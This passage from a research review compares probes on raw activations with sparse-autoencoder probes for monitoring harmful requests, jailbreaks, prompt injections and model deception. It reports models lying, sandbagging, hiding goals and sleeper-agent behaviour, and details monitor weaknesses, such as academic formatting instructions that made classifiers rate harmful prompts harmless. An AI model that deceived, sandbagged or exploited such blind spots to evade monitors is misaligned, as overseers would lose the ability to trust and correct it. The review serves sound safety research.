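
Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether the advantage of pooled features survives a better way of pooling raw activations. Their attention-pooled probe learns two vectors, q and v. The first determines how much weight each token gets, and the second determines its score:

score = Σₜ αₜ(v·hₜ), where αₜ = exp(q·hₜ)/Σₛ exp(q·hₛ)

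In the earlier example, averaging diluted one token's score of 10 to 0.01 because the other 999 tokens scored 0. If q·h is 10 for that token and 0 for the rest, attention pooling gives that token about 96% of the weight, and the pooled score is about 9.6. So the probe can detect a brief signal without a dictionary.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared the methods on classification tasks drawn from their collection of 113, using 60 of them for the pooled probes:

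| Dictionary probe | Raw alternatives | Tasks on which the dictionary probe won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or max-pooled | Last token or attention-pooled | 8.7% |

In the last comparison, they used validation data to choose between the versions. Pooling made dictionary probes look nearly nine times as successful, but more than half of those wins disappeared when the comparison included the stronger raw probe. Tillman and Mossing did not test an attention-pooled raw probe, so their result supports pooled features over a simple raw probe, but not over the best raw probe an operator could train.

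### Scarce examples and unreliable labels

A dictionary might still help when good labels are scarce. If one feature already represents the concept, a probe should need only a few examples to find it. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this idea mainly on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks ranged from recognising happy tweets to judging whether one statement implies another.

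For each task, they ranked the features by how much their average strength differed between the two classes, and trained probes on the top 16 or 128. They compared these probes with five kinds of classifier trained on raw activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks. They picked the best method for each task on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. They checked whether including dictionary probes among the options improved the test scores.

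With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the procedure chose a dictionary probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. The researchers then tested harder conditions, with as few as two training examples or with one class making up as little as 5% of the data. Dictionary probes did not meaningfully improve the average score in any setting.

They also flipped up to half of the training labels at random. This corrupts the validation data too, so they compared logistic regression with a single dictionary probe, and again the dictionary probe had no advantage on average. Smith and colleagues, however, interpret the same study as showing that sparse probes can do better when the labels are highly corrupted.

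One case does support that reading. CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, contains many questionable labels. When Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, the majority disagreed with the original label on 25% of them. On those sentences, a single feature that fires on ungrammatical text matched the vote more often than a probe on 128 features, which did better than a probe on raw activations. The classifiers with fewer inputs were apparently less able to learn the bad labels. Over the whole test set, though, the three were about equally accurate.

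No probe in these experiments could read more than 128 features, so the results reflect feature selection as well as information loss. Scores rose with the number of features the probe could read and with the number the dictionary kept active on each token. Dictionary size, which ranged from 16,000 to a million features, made little difference. An operator choosing among open dictionaries should therefore probably give more weight to the number of active features per token than to dictionary size.

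Bricken and colleagues found that extra biology text in the dictionary's training data improved detection on every test set except the human-written one. Using text in the same conversational format as the model's training data, for both the dictionary and the classifier, also mattered. Biological misuse is a narrower subject than harmful intent, which may be why biology text helped Anthropic's dictionary more than harmful prompts helped the DeepMind team's. But Tillman and Mossing got good results without specialised data, so differences in training data cannot be the only reason the studies disagree.

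### Misuse from unfamiliar sources

Evidence is mixed on whether dictionaries help with languages, formats and attacks absent from a monitor's training data. The most favourable result comes from Bricken and colleagues, who translated synthetic prompts into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, and encoded some in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. The feature classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 on these prompts, compared with 0.90 for the raw-activation classifier.

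Other translation tests had the opposite result. Tillman and Mossing trained probes to detect harassment and violence in English passages and tested them in other languages. Among probes with the same score in English, those using pooled features did worse in other languages than those using raw last-token activations. Features hurt transfer in two of four tests, which covered transfer between languages or between single messages and conversations.

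Kantamneni and colleagues found out how one such failure happened. They trained probes to recognise whether an English sentence contained the phrase "living room", then tested them on French translations. The best feature's AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.64 because it fired strongly on the English phrase and not at all on the French one. A person reading its label, "mentions of living rooms", would have had no reason to expect this. A feature for nerve agents could have the same hidden limitation. Across eight tests with altered data, raw probes generally did better than dictionary probes.

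#### Holding out whole datasets

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) provides the largest test on unfamiliar attacks, with about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The prompts include direct harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material such as emails. Fomin trained the probes on all the datasets but one, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The raw probe for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when every dataset appeared in training. On held-out datasets, it had 0.912 and the dictionary probe had 0.838.

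Those two headline scores come from different layers, but Fomin also gives the raw probe's accuracy at the dictionary's layer. Weighted by the number of prompts, the held-out results were:

| Model | Raw probe | Code probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 27 | 82.3% | 74.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, layer 50 | 83.0% | 81.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 42 | 68.3% | 76.2% |

The Gemma result is an exception to the usual ranking, but it may reflect the choice of alarm threshold more than the information in the activations. Fomin also reports a held-out AUROC of 0.920 for Gemma, apparently for the raw probe, slightly higher than Llama's. If that figure is for the raw probe, the probe ranked prompts well but its threshold was badly placed, and an operator could adjust it.

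The Llama 8B code probe was more accurate than the raw probe on seven of the 17 held-out sets (Fomin merged two of the datasets for this test). About three-fifths of the raw probe's overall lead comes from one large set of instructions hidden in emails, code and tables, where the raw probe was 59.9% accurate and the code probe 26.1%. On another set of hidden instructions, placed in the output of software tools, the Llama 70B code probe caught every attack, while the raw probe at the same layer caught 28.7%. The raw probe had access to all the information the code probe used but had not learned to use it.

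Failures to generalise can therefore look like information lost in compression. In Fomin's test, a small neural network had a held-out AUROC of only 0.841, almost the same as the dictionary probe's, even though it was apparently trained on the same raw, uncompressed activations as the linear probe.

One reason may be that dictionaries make it easier for a probe to learn to recognise datasets instead of attacks. Fomin trained classifiers to identify which dataset a prompt came from. They were right 96.6% of the time when reading the code and 86.4% when reading raw activations at the same layer. Many of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe can predict the label by recognising the source, but this doesn't help on a new dataset. Fomin found that 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features for Llama 8B, and 44% for Gemma, lost at least half of their weight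 or changed sign when some dataset was left out of training.

### Detecting known misuse and discovering new kinds

In *Position*, a paper for the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that detection is the wrong test of what dictionaries do best. In detection, someone already knows the concept and can label examples of it. A probe on raw activations can learn directly from those labels, while a dictionary has to represent the concept without having seen them. Peng and colleagues think dictionaries are more useful when nobody knows in advance which concept matters, because a dictionary provides a long list of candidates to search.

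A feature can also help investigators discover new kinds of misuse even if it misses too many cases to be used for monitoring. Suppose a feature fires on 40 of 100 prompts that use a new method of fraud. A monitor that relies on this feature would miss the other 60, but 40 examples may be plenty for an investigator to recognise the method, define it, label more prompts and train a raw probe. The feature is then no longer needed, so the cases it missed don't matter.

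The misuse experiments have produced discoveries of this kind, though so far mostly about flaws in the training data. Besides DeepMind's question marks, Bricken and colleagues found a feature for academic formatting instructions that their classifier treated as a sign of harmlessness. They wrote three such instructions and added each to 300 harmful prompts. Both the feature classifier and the raw-activation classifier then rated almost all of the prompts harmless. Both had learned the same bad rule, which the researchers found by inspecting features. When they looked for weaknesses using the individual numbers in the raw activations, they found only phrases such as "Thanks so much for your help!", which had far less effect.

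Raw probes can also reveal such flaws. In a dataset meant to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's, Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a dictionary feature for punctuation was a good predictor, because the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. They then ran a raw probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it also responded most strongly to punctuation. The dictionary's practical advantage was separating the probe's evidence into many labelled parts, whereas a raw probe gives one combined score.

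Peng and colleagues do not rule out dictionaries for known concepts, and they cite some newer positive results, especially where cost matters. An operator can also use both methods, searching the dictionary for unexpected patterns and running a probe on raw activations for known kinds of misuse. But searching the dictionary won't reveal a new kind of misuse if the dictionary never learned a feature for it.

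## Experiments on detecting deception from raw and compressed activations

Deceptive answers are harder to label than harmful requests. Anyone can see that a request for a nerve-agent recipe is harmful by reading it, but whether an answer is deceptive depends on what the model believed when it answered. This makes the labels uncertain in every experiment on deception, including those that compare raw and compressed activations.

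Several of these experiments build on *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, a 2025 paper by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research. They trained a linear probe on residual-stream activations from a model instructed to be honest or deceptive, and tested it in scenarios where the model might deceive without being told to. In one, the model plays a trading bot that receives an insider tip, and its boss later asks whether it had inside information when it traded. Another involves sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues write in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) that the Apollo study showed that linear probes can generalise from factual falsehoods to strategic deception.

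Such probes may still detect something narrower than deception. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out that so-called deception probes are often trained as lie detectors. A probe that has learned to recognise false statements could miss an answer that misleads by omission.

### Raw and code probes on the same lies

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared raw and code probes on Gemma 2 27B. They took activations from layer 31 of 46 and codes from an open Gemma Scope dictionary with 131,072 features, trained on the pretrained version of the model. They trained the probes on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset in which an assistant either tells a user the truth or lies by fabrication, omission or exaggeration. They tested them on four sets from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies by open models:

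- In Convincing Game, the model tries to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human.
- In Gender Secret, the model has learned the user's gender and denies knowing it.
- In Harm-Pressure Choice, the model gives a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question about biosecurity or cybersecurity because a right one might help someone do harm.
- In Harm-Pressure Knowledge, the model denies knowing how to do something hazardous.

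They also trained separate probes on half of each test set and tested them on the other half. For these probes, they added the question "Was your last response deceptive?", filled in the reply "No", and read the activation at the end instead of reading the answer itself. The table gives the AUROC of the linear probes.

| Test set | Raw, trained on DolusChat | Code, trained on DolusChat | Raw, trained on half the test set | Code, trained on half the test set |
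|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Gender Secret | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Harm-Pressure Knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The probes trained on DolusChat are weak evidence about compression. Most of their scores on raw activations are close to guessing or worse, so there was little successful detection for the dictionary to reduce. The probes trained on the test sets are better evidence, and they average 0.77 on both raw activations and codes. The dictionary therefore kept nearly all of the signal that a linear probe could find.

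That result is encouraging for compression, but it covers only one layer and one dictionary, and Moustafa and colleagues did not test whether the small differences were statistically significant. A probe trained and tested on the same dataset can also exploit wording or topics that correlate with the label. When the DeepMind team compared probes for harmful requests, nearly all of the performance loss from compression was on unfamiliar prompts. The Gemma experiment cannot show whether the same is true of lies, because even the raw probe mostly failed on unfamiliar lies.

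Moustafa and colleagues describe the harm-pressure sets as a partial exception where dictionary features sometimes helped. The AUROC scores barely support this, since no probe gained more than 0.01 on either set. The share of lies caught did rise in a few cases. For example, a probe that also used interactions between pairs of inputs caught 20% of the lies in Harm-Pressure Knowledge from raw activations and 36% from the code. But its AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.48, so it was probably flagging more honest answers as well as more lies.

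#### A probe that reads the signal backwards

An AUROC of 0.35 means that honest answers usually scored higher than lies. The effect was much stronger in Mistral Small 3.1 24B, where a raw linear probe trained on DolusChat scored 0.13 on Harm-Pressure Knowledge. Reversing its scores would have given 0.87, and a probe trained on half the test set reached 0.95. The activations therefore contained a strong signal of deception, but the DolusChat probe usually ranked honest answers above lies.

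Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents direct fabrications and false denials of hazardous knowledge in opposite ways. They also note that lies under harm pressure are mixed up with refusals and other safety behaviour. Whatever the reason, an operator without labelled examples of such lies would not know to reverse the probe, even with a better dictionary.

### Features labelled "deception"

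An operator could watch features that already have a label such as "deception" instead of training a probe. Language models write most of these labels.

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested such features with a game adapted from Secret Hitler, a party game about hidden roles. The model reads a made-up transcript in which it is the secret leader of one side and the other players demand to know its allegiance. If it tells the truth, it will probably lose. All 38 models lied at least once, although some played only a few times.

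The researchers then checked which Gemma Scope features were active during the lies. In most cases, the features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" did not activate, but one labelled "secrecy in interactions" activated reliably.

A likely explanation is that the labels describe the subject of a text, not what the writer is doing. A feature for betrayal might fire on a novel about a treacherous friend but not on a player who calmly lies about which side they are on. The "secrecy" feature may similarly respond to any game about hidden roles, in which case it would fire on honest players too.

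DeLeeuw and colleagues also turned more than 100 deception-related features up and down in Llama 3.3 70B, but the model kept lying, although the same technique stopped it from mentioning bananas. The failure to stop the lying is weaker evidence against using the features for detection, because the best place to control a behaviour may be a poor place to detect it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) found the most effective directions for steering Llama 3.1 70B at the last token of the prompt, where a probe for uninstructed deception scored only 0.604.

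Neither the silent features nor the failed steering shows that the code lost information. Testing that would require training a code probe on lies and honest answers from the game. DeLeeuw and colleagues did examine whole codes in a different setting, using 149 prompts about insider trading. The codes visibly separated responses in which the model made the trade from those in which it refused. But the features that differed most in Llama 8B had labels such as "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code", so they may have detected only that a trade was taking place. The experiment also compared responses by whether the model made an illegal trade, not whether it lied about one.

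#### Finding features by what they do

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) ignored the labels and searched for features that changed when they told a model to lie. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to mark factual statements "True" or "False", with an instruction to be honest, a neutral instruction or an instruction to deceive. They then compared each feature's average strength at the last token before the answer.

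A few features changed a lot with the instruction. At layer 16 of Llama, one of the two most sensitive features was active almost only under the honest instruction. At layer 32, one was active mainly under the deceptive instruction. The codes for honest and neutral instructions were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity above 0.95.

These features may detect the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself. The deceptive prompt described the model as "a dishonest AI assistant", and the averages included every answer, whether or not the model obeyed. On one set of general claims, Llama still gave the correct answer about 30% of the time when told to lie. Comparing those correct answers with the false ones given under the same instruction would be a better way to find a feature for lying.

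The two studies are therefore compatible. Dictionaries contain features that respond strongly to an order to deceive, but a feature labelled "deception" may not activate when the model lies without being told to. An operator should test a feature on examples of the behaviour before relying on it, whatever its label.

#### Whether a single deception feature exists

Even a perfect dictionary might have no single feature for deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) compares deception to a discovered attack in chess, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. A chess program may often use this tactic without any component that represents it, because it finds each move through a general search. Likewise, a model might deceive in many situations without using a common mechanism. Smith et al. expect simple, reflex-like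 kinds of deception to have separate mechanisms.

FAR.AI, a research organisation, is more optimistic about detecting strategic deception. Its deception team argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) that a model probably needs a strong internal representation of the truth to keep a false story consistent. Both views could be right about different lies, because a model needs a story for an elaborate cover-up but not for a reflexive "no".

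### Raw probes also miss deception

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues trained linear probes on raw activations to detect lies in DolusChat. The probes read the last token of the answer at the model's middle layer. In an appendix, the researchers separated lies Llama models told after an added instruction to deceive from lies told without one. They used a paired version of AUROC, which compares each lie only with an honest answer to the same prompt.

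| Model | Source of the probe's training answers | Uninstructed lies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | The model itself | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original DolusChat answers | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | The model itself | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Original DolusChat answers | 0.53 |

The scores for instructed lies ranged from 0.90 to 1.00. At the normal alarm threshold, the probes flagged only 9% of the uninstructed lies from the 8B model and 2% of those from the 70B model.

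The overall AUROC for the 70B model was 0.98 despite this weakness, because only 122 of the 2,928 lies in the test were uninstructed. A probe that detected instructed lies perfectly and guessed on the others would still score about 0.98. Comparing raw and code probes on such a mixture would mostly measure how well they detect instructed lies.

No dictionary was involved, so sparse compression cannot explain the failure. Reading only one token at one layer may have contributed, and so may the training data. Some of the deceptive answers Llama generated contain stage directions such as "nervous smile" and "laughs nervously". A probe trained on them could learn to recognise this acting and miss lies told in an ordinary tone.

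#### Some of the lies may not be lies

The uninstructed lies were also subtle. In one example, a religious leader asks a logistics system whether donation shipments are safe, after an audit has found that explosives disguised as religious artefacts passed through the system's checkpoint. The "truthful" and "deceptive" answers both disclose this in almost the same words, and the probe scores both at 0.09. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues therefore do not treat the result as strong evidence that the detector is broken.

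A simple calculation shows how many bad labels it would take to explain the result. Suppose that in a share q of the pairs, neither answer is really deceptive. A perfect detector would have to guess on those pairs, so its score would be

1 − q/2

To account for the whole gap, bad labels would have to affect 56% of the pairs for a score of 0.72 and 94% for a score of 0.53. A smaller share of bad labels could account for part of it.

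#### Training on uninstructed lies

Luikham got much better results by training on the kind of deception the probe was supposed to detect. The experiment gave Llama 3.1 70B scenarios containing a fact and then asked about that fact. Some prompts told the model to be honest, to fabricate or to omit information. Others merely gave it a reason to deceive. These are the results at layer 35:

| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | AUROC |
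|---|---|---|
| Uninstructed answers | Uninstructed answers | 0.981 |
| Instructed prompts | Uninstructed answers | 0.918 |
| Uninstructed answers | Instructed answers | 0.999 |
| Uninstructed prompts, last token | Uninstructed prompts, last token | 0.604 |

Raw activations can evidently contain a clear signal of uninstructed deception. The scores from Luikham's test are not directly comparable with those of Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, who compared two answers to the same prompt. In Luikham's test, a probe could score higher by recognising scenarios in which the model tends to lie. This shortcut probably helped little, because such scenarios should be recognisable before the answer begins, and the probe scored only 0.604 at that point.

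Training on instructed deception caused a larger problem when the probe had to identify the type of deception. It recognised only 16% of uninstructed fabrications and 39% of omissions, although it classified almost every honest answer correctly. The directions for instructed and uninstructed deception had cosine similarities of about 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with 0.01 by chance. The two therefore share part of their representation, but a probe trained on one can still miss much of the other. A code probe would presumably have the same problem even if its dictionary lost no information.

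### Why labels for deception are hard to trust

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They argue that researchers do not yet have enough examples that clearly meet this definition, or enough honest examples to compare them with.

Some apparent deception may be a reflex, as when an opossum plays dead and misleads predators without planning to. The switch to insecure code in Anthropic's sleeper agents may also be a reflex. A probe that detects this reflex may not detect a model that decides to deceive because of how it expects people to react. Researchers can tell the two apart by changing what the model believes about its audience and checking whether its behaviour changes.

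Role play can also make it unclear whether a model intends to deceive. In the insider-trading test that Apollo used, the prompt tells the model to act as a trading bot called Alpha. The model may treat the boss as a fictional character and not intend to deceive anyone real. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, that cast it as a Secret Service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini's answer described the agent's posture and steady voice, as a novel would. When they asked Gemini who had probably written prompts like this, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

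A prompt can also change what the model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, the researchers found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. With MASK prompts, telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked. If the Qwen prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake.

These problems affect some of the data behind the Gemma comparison. The Qwen prompt was similar to those in Convincing Game. In an earlier version of the harm-pressure questions, Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong answer and openly explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, which is unusual in deception. The benchmark's creators have since revised those questions, and other models may respond differently.

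#### How bad labels distort the comparison

Random labelling errors make the difference between raw and compressed activations look smaller. If the two classes are equally common and a share ρ of the labels in each is wrong at random, then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − 2ρ)(true AUROC − 0.5)

Suppose a raw probe has a true AUROC of 0.99 and a code probe has 0.94. If 15% of the labels were wrong, their measured AUROCs would be about 0.84 and 0.81. The difference would shrink from 0.05 to 0.035, which a small experiment could easily miss. This error rate is realistic, since Luikham checked 120 of the language model judge's ratings by hand and disagreed with 15% for fabrication and 18% for omission.

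Systematic labelling errors can reverse the conclusion. Suppose every answer labelled "deceptive" is actually role play. A dictionary that keeps the signal for role play but drops the one for deception will look harmless, because the probes on raw and compressed activations will both score well. A dictionary that keeps the deception signal but drops the role-play signal will look terrible, even though it has kept what the operator needs. A larger dataset with the same labelling error would not correct either mistake.

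#### Testing knowing falsehoods instead

Researchers can get clearer labels from the model's written reasoning, which may include a stated intention to deceive. But Smith, Chughtai and Nanda point out that this method labels deception as honest whenever the reasoning doesn't mention it. A detector could then score well by recognising only the deception that a person could find by reading the text.

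In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) instead look for knowing falsehoods, which are statements that the model believes to be false. Their training examples contain evidence of the truth, such as a software tool's result that the model then misreports. They collected 163,016 transcripts and estimate, based on a language model's assessment, that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. The narrower target excludes true but misleading statements. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda warn that role play and changing beliefs remain a problem.

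The new dataset allowed a test in which the text could not reveal whether a model was lying. Two specially trained models gave the same denial of having a particular hidden goal, but one of them did have it. A probe that read six layers and every token of the final exchange separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold chosen on familiar data, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. Given this result, earlier researchers' failures to detect hidden goals with probes probably had more to do with the probes and their training data than with information missing from the activations.

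Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues used raw activations for all four probe designs. The same pair of denials would make a good test of a dictionary, because a probe reading the dictionary's codes could not succeed by recognising a difference in wording. However, training a model to have a hidden goal changes its activations, so a dictionary trained on the original model might reconstruct the new activations poorly. If the code probe failed, researchers would need to repeat the test with a dictionary trained on the altered models before attributing the failure to compression in general.

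## Experiments that search the reconstruction error for the missing signal

Any information a dictionary drops must be in the reconstruction error e, either alone or combined with the code. Researchers have therefore begun training probes on e to test whether a probe on the code scores lower because information was lost, but they have not yet done this with lies and honest answers.

### What an error probe can prove

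A successful error probe shows that e contains the signal, but the code may contain it too. Suppose the dictionary reproduces the direction that separates lies from honest answers at 90% of its true strength, and the other 10% goes into e. Shrinkage alone does not change AUROC, so the error probe and the reconstruction probe would both do exactly as well as a raw probe, and the monitor would have lost nothing. Some overlap of this kind is likely in practice, since the reconstructions Engels and colleagues studied were also somewhat shrunken.

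A better test compares a probe on ĥ alone with a probe on ĥ and e together. In the table below, each clue separates lies from honest answers by two standard deviations, with normally distributed noise.

| What the dictionary does | AUROC from ĥ | AUROC from e | AUROC from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks the only clue by 10% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Drops the only clue | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Keeps one clue and drops another, independent one | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

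Separate probes on the reconstruction and the error each score 0.92 whether the dictionary has shrunk the only clue or dropped a second one, so distinguishing the two cases requires the joint probe.

Separate probes are sometimes enough to show that adding e to ĥ helps. A joint probe can always use e alone, so the best joint probe is at least as good as the best error probe. If both separate probes were well fitted and the error probe beats the reconstruction probe, adding e must help.

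Comparing raw and reconstruction probes is a version of the same test, because adding e to ĥ gives h. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured a loss of 0.048 on unfamiliar harmful requests, which is in effect the gain from adding the error back. A probe on e can then test whether the dictionary dropped the signal. If it did, and e alone carries the signal, the probe should find it.

An error probe can also succeed for uninteresting reasons, so it needs controls:

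- **Norm.** Dictionaries often reconstruct unusual text badly, so e may be longer for one class simply because its examples come from an unusual source. A classifier that sees only the length of the vector shows how much this explains.
- **Text length.** If the deceptive answers in a dataset are longer than the honest ones, a classifier that sees only the number of tokens will also score well.
- **Bag of words.** A classifier trained on word counts, with no information about word order, shows whether the vocabulary gives the label away.
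- **Shuffled labels.** The score with the real labels should be well above the scores of probes retrained on shuffled ones.

These controls matter for raw and code probes too. The norm needs particular attention here because a dictionary's failures depend strongly on how familiar the text is.

### A benchmark for jailbreaks

Some of the largest reported losses from compression come from SAEGuardBench, a benchmark that Rahman, in *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* (2026), used to compare eight detection methods on six datasets and four models. The code probes did worse on every model:

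| Model | Raw AUROC | Code AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.949 | 0.712 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.867 | 0.477 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.922 | 0.709 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.000 | 0.949 |

The gap persisted across layers, with wider dictionaries and nonlinear classifiers, and when the probes had to transfer to other data. Rahman concludes that dictionary training discards directions that have little variance but separate safe prompts from unsafe ones well.

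Two further results are meant to locate the missing signal. The first uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. In a subspace related to safety, the second component accounted for 13% of the variance in the reconstruction but 58% of the variance in the error. In the other result, a probe given both the code and the raw activations recovered 88–106% of the raw probe's performance.

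The variance figures are weaker evidence than they look, because they are percentages of different totals. If the subspace had a total variance of 90 in the reconstruction and 10 in the error, the component's variance would be 11.7 in the reconstruction (13% of 90) and 5.8 in the error (58% of 10), so the reconstruction would still hold more of it. The error would hold more only if its total variance were above about 22% of the reconstruction's. Even then, a direction can vary a lot for reasons unrelated to safety.

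The recovery result does not isolate the error either. A probe that receives h can ignore z and match the raw probe, so a recovery of about 100% adds little to the finding that h works better than z. Joining e, rather than h, to z would be a cleaner test. With unlimited training data, the two tests would be equivalent for linear probes, which can compute e from h and z. With limited data, some of the improvement may come from h repeating information already in z in a compact form that is easier to use.

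The probe that scored 88% would have scored 100% if it had ignored the code, so on that model the extra features made it worse. It may have overfitted, or learned patterns that did not hold in the test data. Either problem could also have lowered the code probe's score, even if the dictionary had lost nothing.

The score of 0.477 for Llama 3.1 8B raises the same doubt. A code with no signal would give 0.5 on average, so this probe did slightly worse than guessing. Yet Fomin's code probe for the same model had an AUROC of 0.838 on held-out datasets of attacks. The two experiments used different data and perhaps a different layer and dictionary, but codes from this model can clearly contain a strong signal. Something in the benchmark's pipeline, such as the choice of token or how the probe was fitted, may explain much of the gap.

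Gallifant, Chen and colleagues report the opposite ranking in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. In their safety-related classification tasks, dictionary features outperformed both the model's hidden states and a bag of words, with a macro F1 above 0.8. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases caught, and macro F1 averages it over the classes. They compared several layers, dictionary sizes and ways of pooling, which suggests that these choices can matter as much as the decision to compress.

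The Llama 3.3 70B result is a more credible measure of compression loss because its code probe clearly worked and the loss of 0.051 is close to what the DeepMind team found on unfamiliar requests.

#### Do safety signals lie in low-variance directions?

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) provides a useful check on Rahman's explanation, although it studies deception rather than jailbreaks. Yoo and Skapars averaged Llama 3.1 8B's activations over each answer and reduced them from 4,096 dimensions to the 100 principal components with the most variance, which they computed from role-played lies. They trained and tested probes on three of Apollo's datasets, two about insider trading and one about sandbagging, using separate examples for training and testing.

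These probes had AUROCs between 0.869 and 0.950, so a clear signal of deception remained after every low-variance direction was removed. This does not rule out Rahman's explanation for jailbreaks, but it is evidence against a general rule that safety signals lie in low-variance directions.

The same experiment shows how a probe can fail even when it has the information it needs. A probe trained on role-played lies, with access to the full activations, scored only 0.706 on one trading dataset and 0.606 on sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars then searched for small sets of components that would make the probe transfer better, and sets of about 15 raised the scores to roughly 0.93 and 0.83. The search used labelled examples from the target datasets, so these figures are upper limits on what an operator could expect without such labels. Using the same number of highest-variance components worked far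 less well.

They also tried a method that needed no target labels. A language model read the examples at each end of each component, described the contrast, and rated how well it would generalise. A probe on the 19 best-rated components scored 0.881 on the trading dataset and 0.662 on sandbagging. Discarding most of the activation improved detection both times because it removed directions that the probe would otherwise have misused. A dictionary could help in the same way if it dropped the misleading directions and kept the useful ones, but a direction's variance is a poor indicator of whether it is useful or misleading.

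### Memorised documents and faulty products

The best-controlled result on reconstruction errors concerns privacy. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation*, an ICML 2026 paper, describes detectors for membership inference, which means working out whether a model saw a given document during fine-tuning. The researchers split each activation into its reconstruction ĥ and error e, and trained detectors on both parts.

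In controlled experiments on Pythia models, reconstruction weakened detection, and the error detectors recovered much of the loss. The error detectors also beat the reconstruction detectors in ten combinations of model and dictionary, spanning six architecture families. Norm, length, bag-of-words and shuffled-label controls did not explain the pattern. Since the error detectors beat the reconstruction detectors, a detector that reads both inputs should also beat one that reads only the reconstruction. This is good evidence that dictionaries can drop a real signal that a fairly simple detector could have used.

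It is much weaker evidence about deception. Fine-tuning on a document probably leaves small traces specific to that document, and learning a feature for them would barely improve a dictionary's reconstruction. If the dictionary was trained before the fine-tuning, it could not have learned them at all. Lying, by contrast, recurs across many texts and may influence everything the model writes afterwards. A dictionary has more opportunity to learn features for it, so reconstruction could lose far less of the signal.

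The comparison is closer for a model that learns to deceive during fine-tuning, as Anthropic's sleeper agents did. A dictionary trained on the original model might leave traces of the new behaviour in the reconstruction error, as it does with memorised documents. An operator who fine-tunes a model and keeps its old dictionary should take this possibility seriously.

#### Keeping or omitting the error

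De Santis, Leo and Brambilla (2026), in *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability*, directly compared a detector's performance with and without the error, using photographs of manufactured products. Their detector, PatchCore, stores vectors for small patches of normal images and scores a new patch by its distance from the nearest stored vector. They trained a dictionary on the differences between new patches and their nearest normal neighbours, with a separate dictionary of 64 features for each of 40 product categories. They then gave the detector different parts of each difference:

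| What the detector receives | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| The whole difference | 0.8724 |
| The reconstruction only | 0.8368 |
| The error only | 0.8697 |

Adding the error to the reconstruction improves the score by 0.036, so the dictionaries lost something useful. Adding the reconstruction to the error improves the score by only 0.003, so the error apparently already contained most of what the reconstruction contributed. The researchers warn that these scores are not additive, because the detector searches again for the nearest normal patch each time.

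The dictionaries in this study were also much worse than a typical language-model dictionary. They learned from a median of 20 images each and kept four features active, and their reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the originals. At that similarity, at least about 75% of a vector's squared length remains in the error, so it is not surprising that the error worked well by itself. It is more surprising that such crude reconstructions kept about 90% of the detector's advantage over guessing.

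The effect of omitting the error also varies widely around the average. Among three further categories, the omission raised the AUROC from 0.89 to about 0.99 for circuit boards but lowered it from 0.74 to about 0.63 for metal parts. An error can contain noise that harms a detector as well as signal that helps it.

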